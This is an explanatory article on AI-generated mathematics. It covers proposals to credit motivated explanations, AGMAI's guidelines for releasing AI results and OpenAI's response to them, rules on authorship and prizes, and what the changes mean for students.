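In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to give new "motivated explanations" credit similar to what they have given new proofs. Such an explanation answers the question "how would you think of that?" and may start with an idea that is not quite right.

For example, a proof of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes might begin by multiplying any finite list of primes together and adding 1. A motivated explanation would begin with the aim, to find a number that no prime on the list divides. If the list is 2, 3 and 5, the product 30 is divisible by all three, so the next number, 31, leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of them. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list.

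Sanderson raises the main objection himself: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." A hiring committee can find out whether a theorem has a proof, but people will disagree about whether an explanation is good. He answers that one can at least ask whether it is clear where each new idea came from. AI may also learn to write good explanations, which would then no longer be reliable evidence of a person's understanding. In late 2026, though, AI was better at finding proofs than at explaining them.

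Sanderson's best example of the current incentives is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large collection of expert introductions to mathematical subjects. Gowers, who edited it, estimates that it took half his working time for about five years. He said winning a Fields Medal had made him feel freer to take on such work.

In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) is more hopeful about research itself. He advises mathematicians to solve harder problems with AI's help and to "think bigger thoughts". He argues that AI had so far solved problems by combining available techniques, partly because training rewards a system only for reaching the final answer. He contrasts this with a lecture in which Bernhard Riemann introduced the general idea of a curved space, or manifold. Einstein used this geometry in his theory of gravity decades later, so no training system could have measured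 the lecture's value in time to reward it.

Avigad's advice to solve harder problems was soon outdated. His essay appeared a day before OpenAI's result on the zeta function and six weeks before the Riemann proof. The advice is also little help to beginners, who need problems within their reach. His point about choosing questions remains more convincing, because there is still little evidence that AI can do this well. The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire had already rejected such reassurances in July. For him, creating new mathematics is a spiritual experience that judging or appreciating a machine's proofs cannot replace.

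### The advisory group's guidelines

After the letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. By the group's own account, they instead formed the independent, nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members include Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Martin Hairer, who signed the letter. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality.

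OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that by September 21 the company's internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and OpenAI had to decide how to release the results. The group asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its guidelines eight days later.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it and give talks in the usual way. It sets extra conditions for results that nobody understands yet. The table compares its main requests with OpenAI's release a week later.

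| Request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Refused |
| For every result, publish the prompts, a reasoning summary, the time and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results and an average computing cost |
| Say how the lab chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, but did not explain the choice in its announcement |
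| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Included Lean code with about 45 percent of the papers and promised more |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

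OpenAI defended testing closed models by saying that the tests help it develop better tools for science, and that it was working to release the model. A company does need to test a model before releasing it. It could use problems with private solutions, as First Proof does, but those are scarce, and most benchmarks with known answers no longer challenge the best models.

The group wants existing nonprofit institutions to choose who receives funding, so that AI labs do not steer research. OpenAI's announcement did not say who would choose. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), the guidelines also call for fair access to the technology, to avoid dividing science into a hierarchy.

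AHM thought OpenAI had ignored the main point. AHM's *Statements* (2026) calls the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind seems to have formally replied to the letter or the guidelines, so the best evidence of their positions is what they have done. The Riemann proof fully met the request for formalization but not the request for a readable paper. Nguyen was speaking for himself, not for Google DeepMind, when he defended machine proofs. The company had published the number of failures among Aletheia's graded solutions months before the guidelines asked for such figures. But the mathematician Jim Portegies complained to Scientific American that the company took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a journal.

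### Authorship and prizes

Many journals had already ruled out AI authors. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, decided that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. AGMAI describes a matching norm that human authors should understand their paper's argument and have verified it themselves. Under the two rules together, a correct proof that nobody understands has no eligible author. Alpöge, who says he has not mastered large parts of the Riemann argument, would not yet qualify as an author. AGMAI's answer is to put such proofs in a repository that gives them a permanent identifier, so that others can cite them.

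The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union supports and more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed, also insists on human responsibility. It urges mathematicians to carefully disclose their use of AI, according to *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications. The paper server Hexagon already requires contributors to disclose AI use.

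Disclosure does not determine how much credit a person deserves. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would still get credit for work such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility. This would stop people from claiming credit for a machine's work, but the standard would change with every new model. A student who spent three years on a theorem could lose most of the credit if a model released the week before the thesis was due could reproduce the proof.

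Prize rules leave similar questions open. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its Millennium prizes based on whether a proof is correct, not on how much of it a person found. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, so the institute will not have to decide that case. Epoch AI labels some solutions "human + AI", a label that does not show how much each contributed.

### What students should learn

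AI's effect on students may matter more than any prize. Advisers often give beginners modest problems to learn from. Avigad says that AI can now easily generate results that would have made respectable publications a year earlier. Abhishek Saha, a mathematics professor in London, wrote in an X post quoted by The Decoder that the best models in his area are at least as good as a "solid and indefatigable PhD student". Gowers fears that fewer people will spend years developing deep expertise, and that the literature could grow enormously while no community understands it.

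Universities have begun to respond. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October, a month after a similar meeting on doctoral education. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving priority to training and funding students and early-career mathematicians. It also recommends that departments value more kinds of work, including exposition, databases and contributions to large collaborations. The report says departments could adopt some of its proposals for hiring and review immediately, but warns that the changes may temporarily increase faculty workloads.
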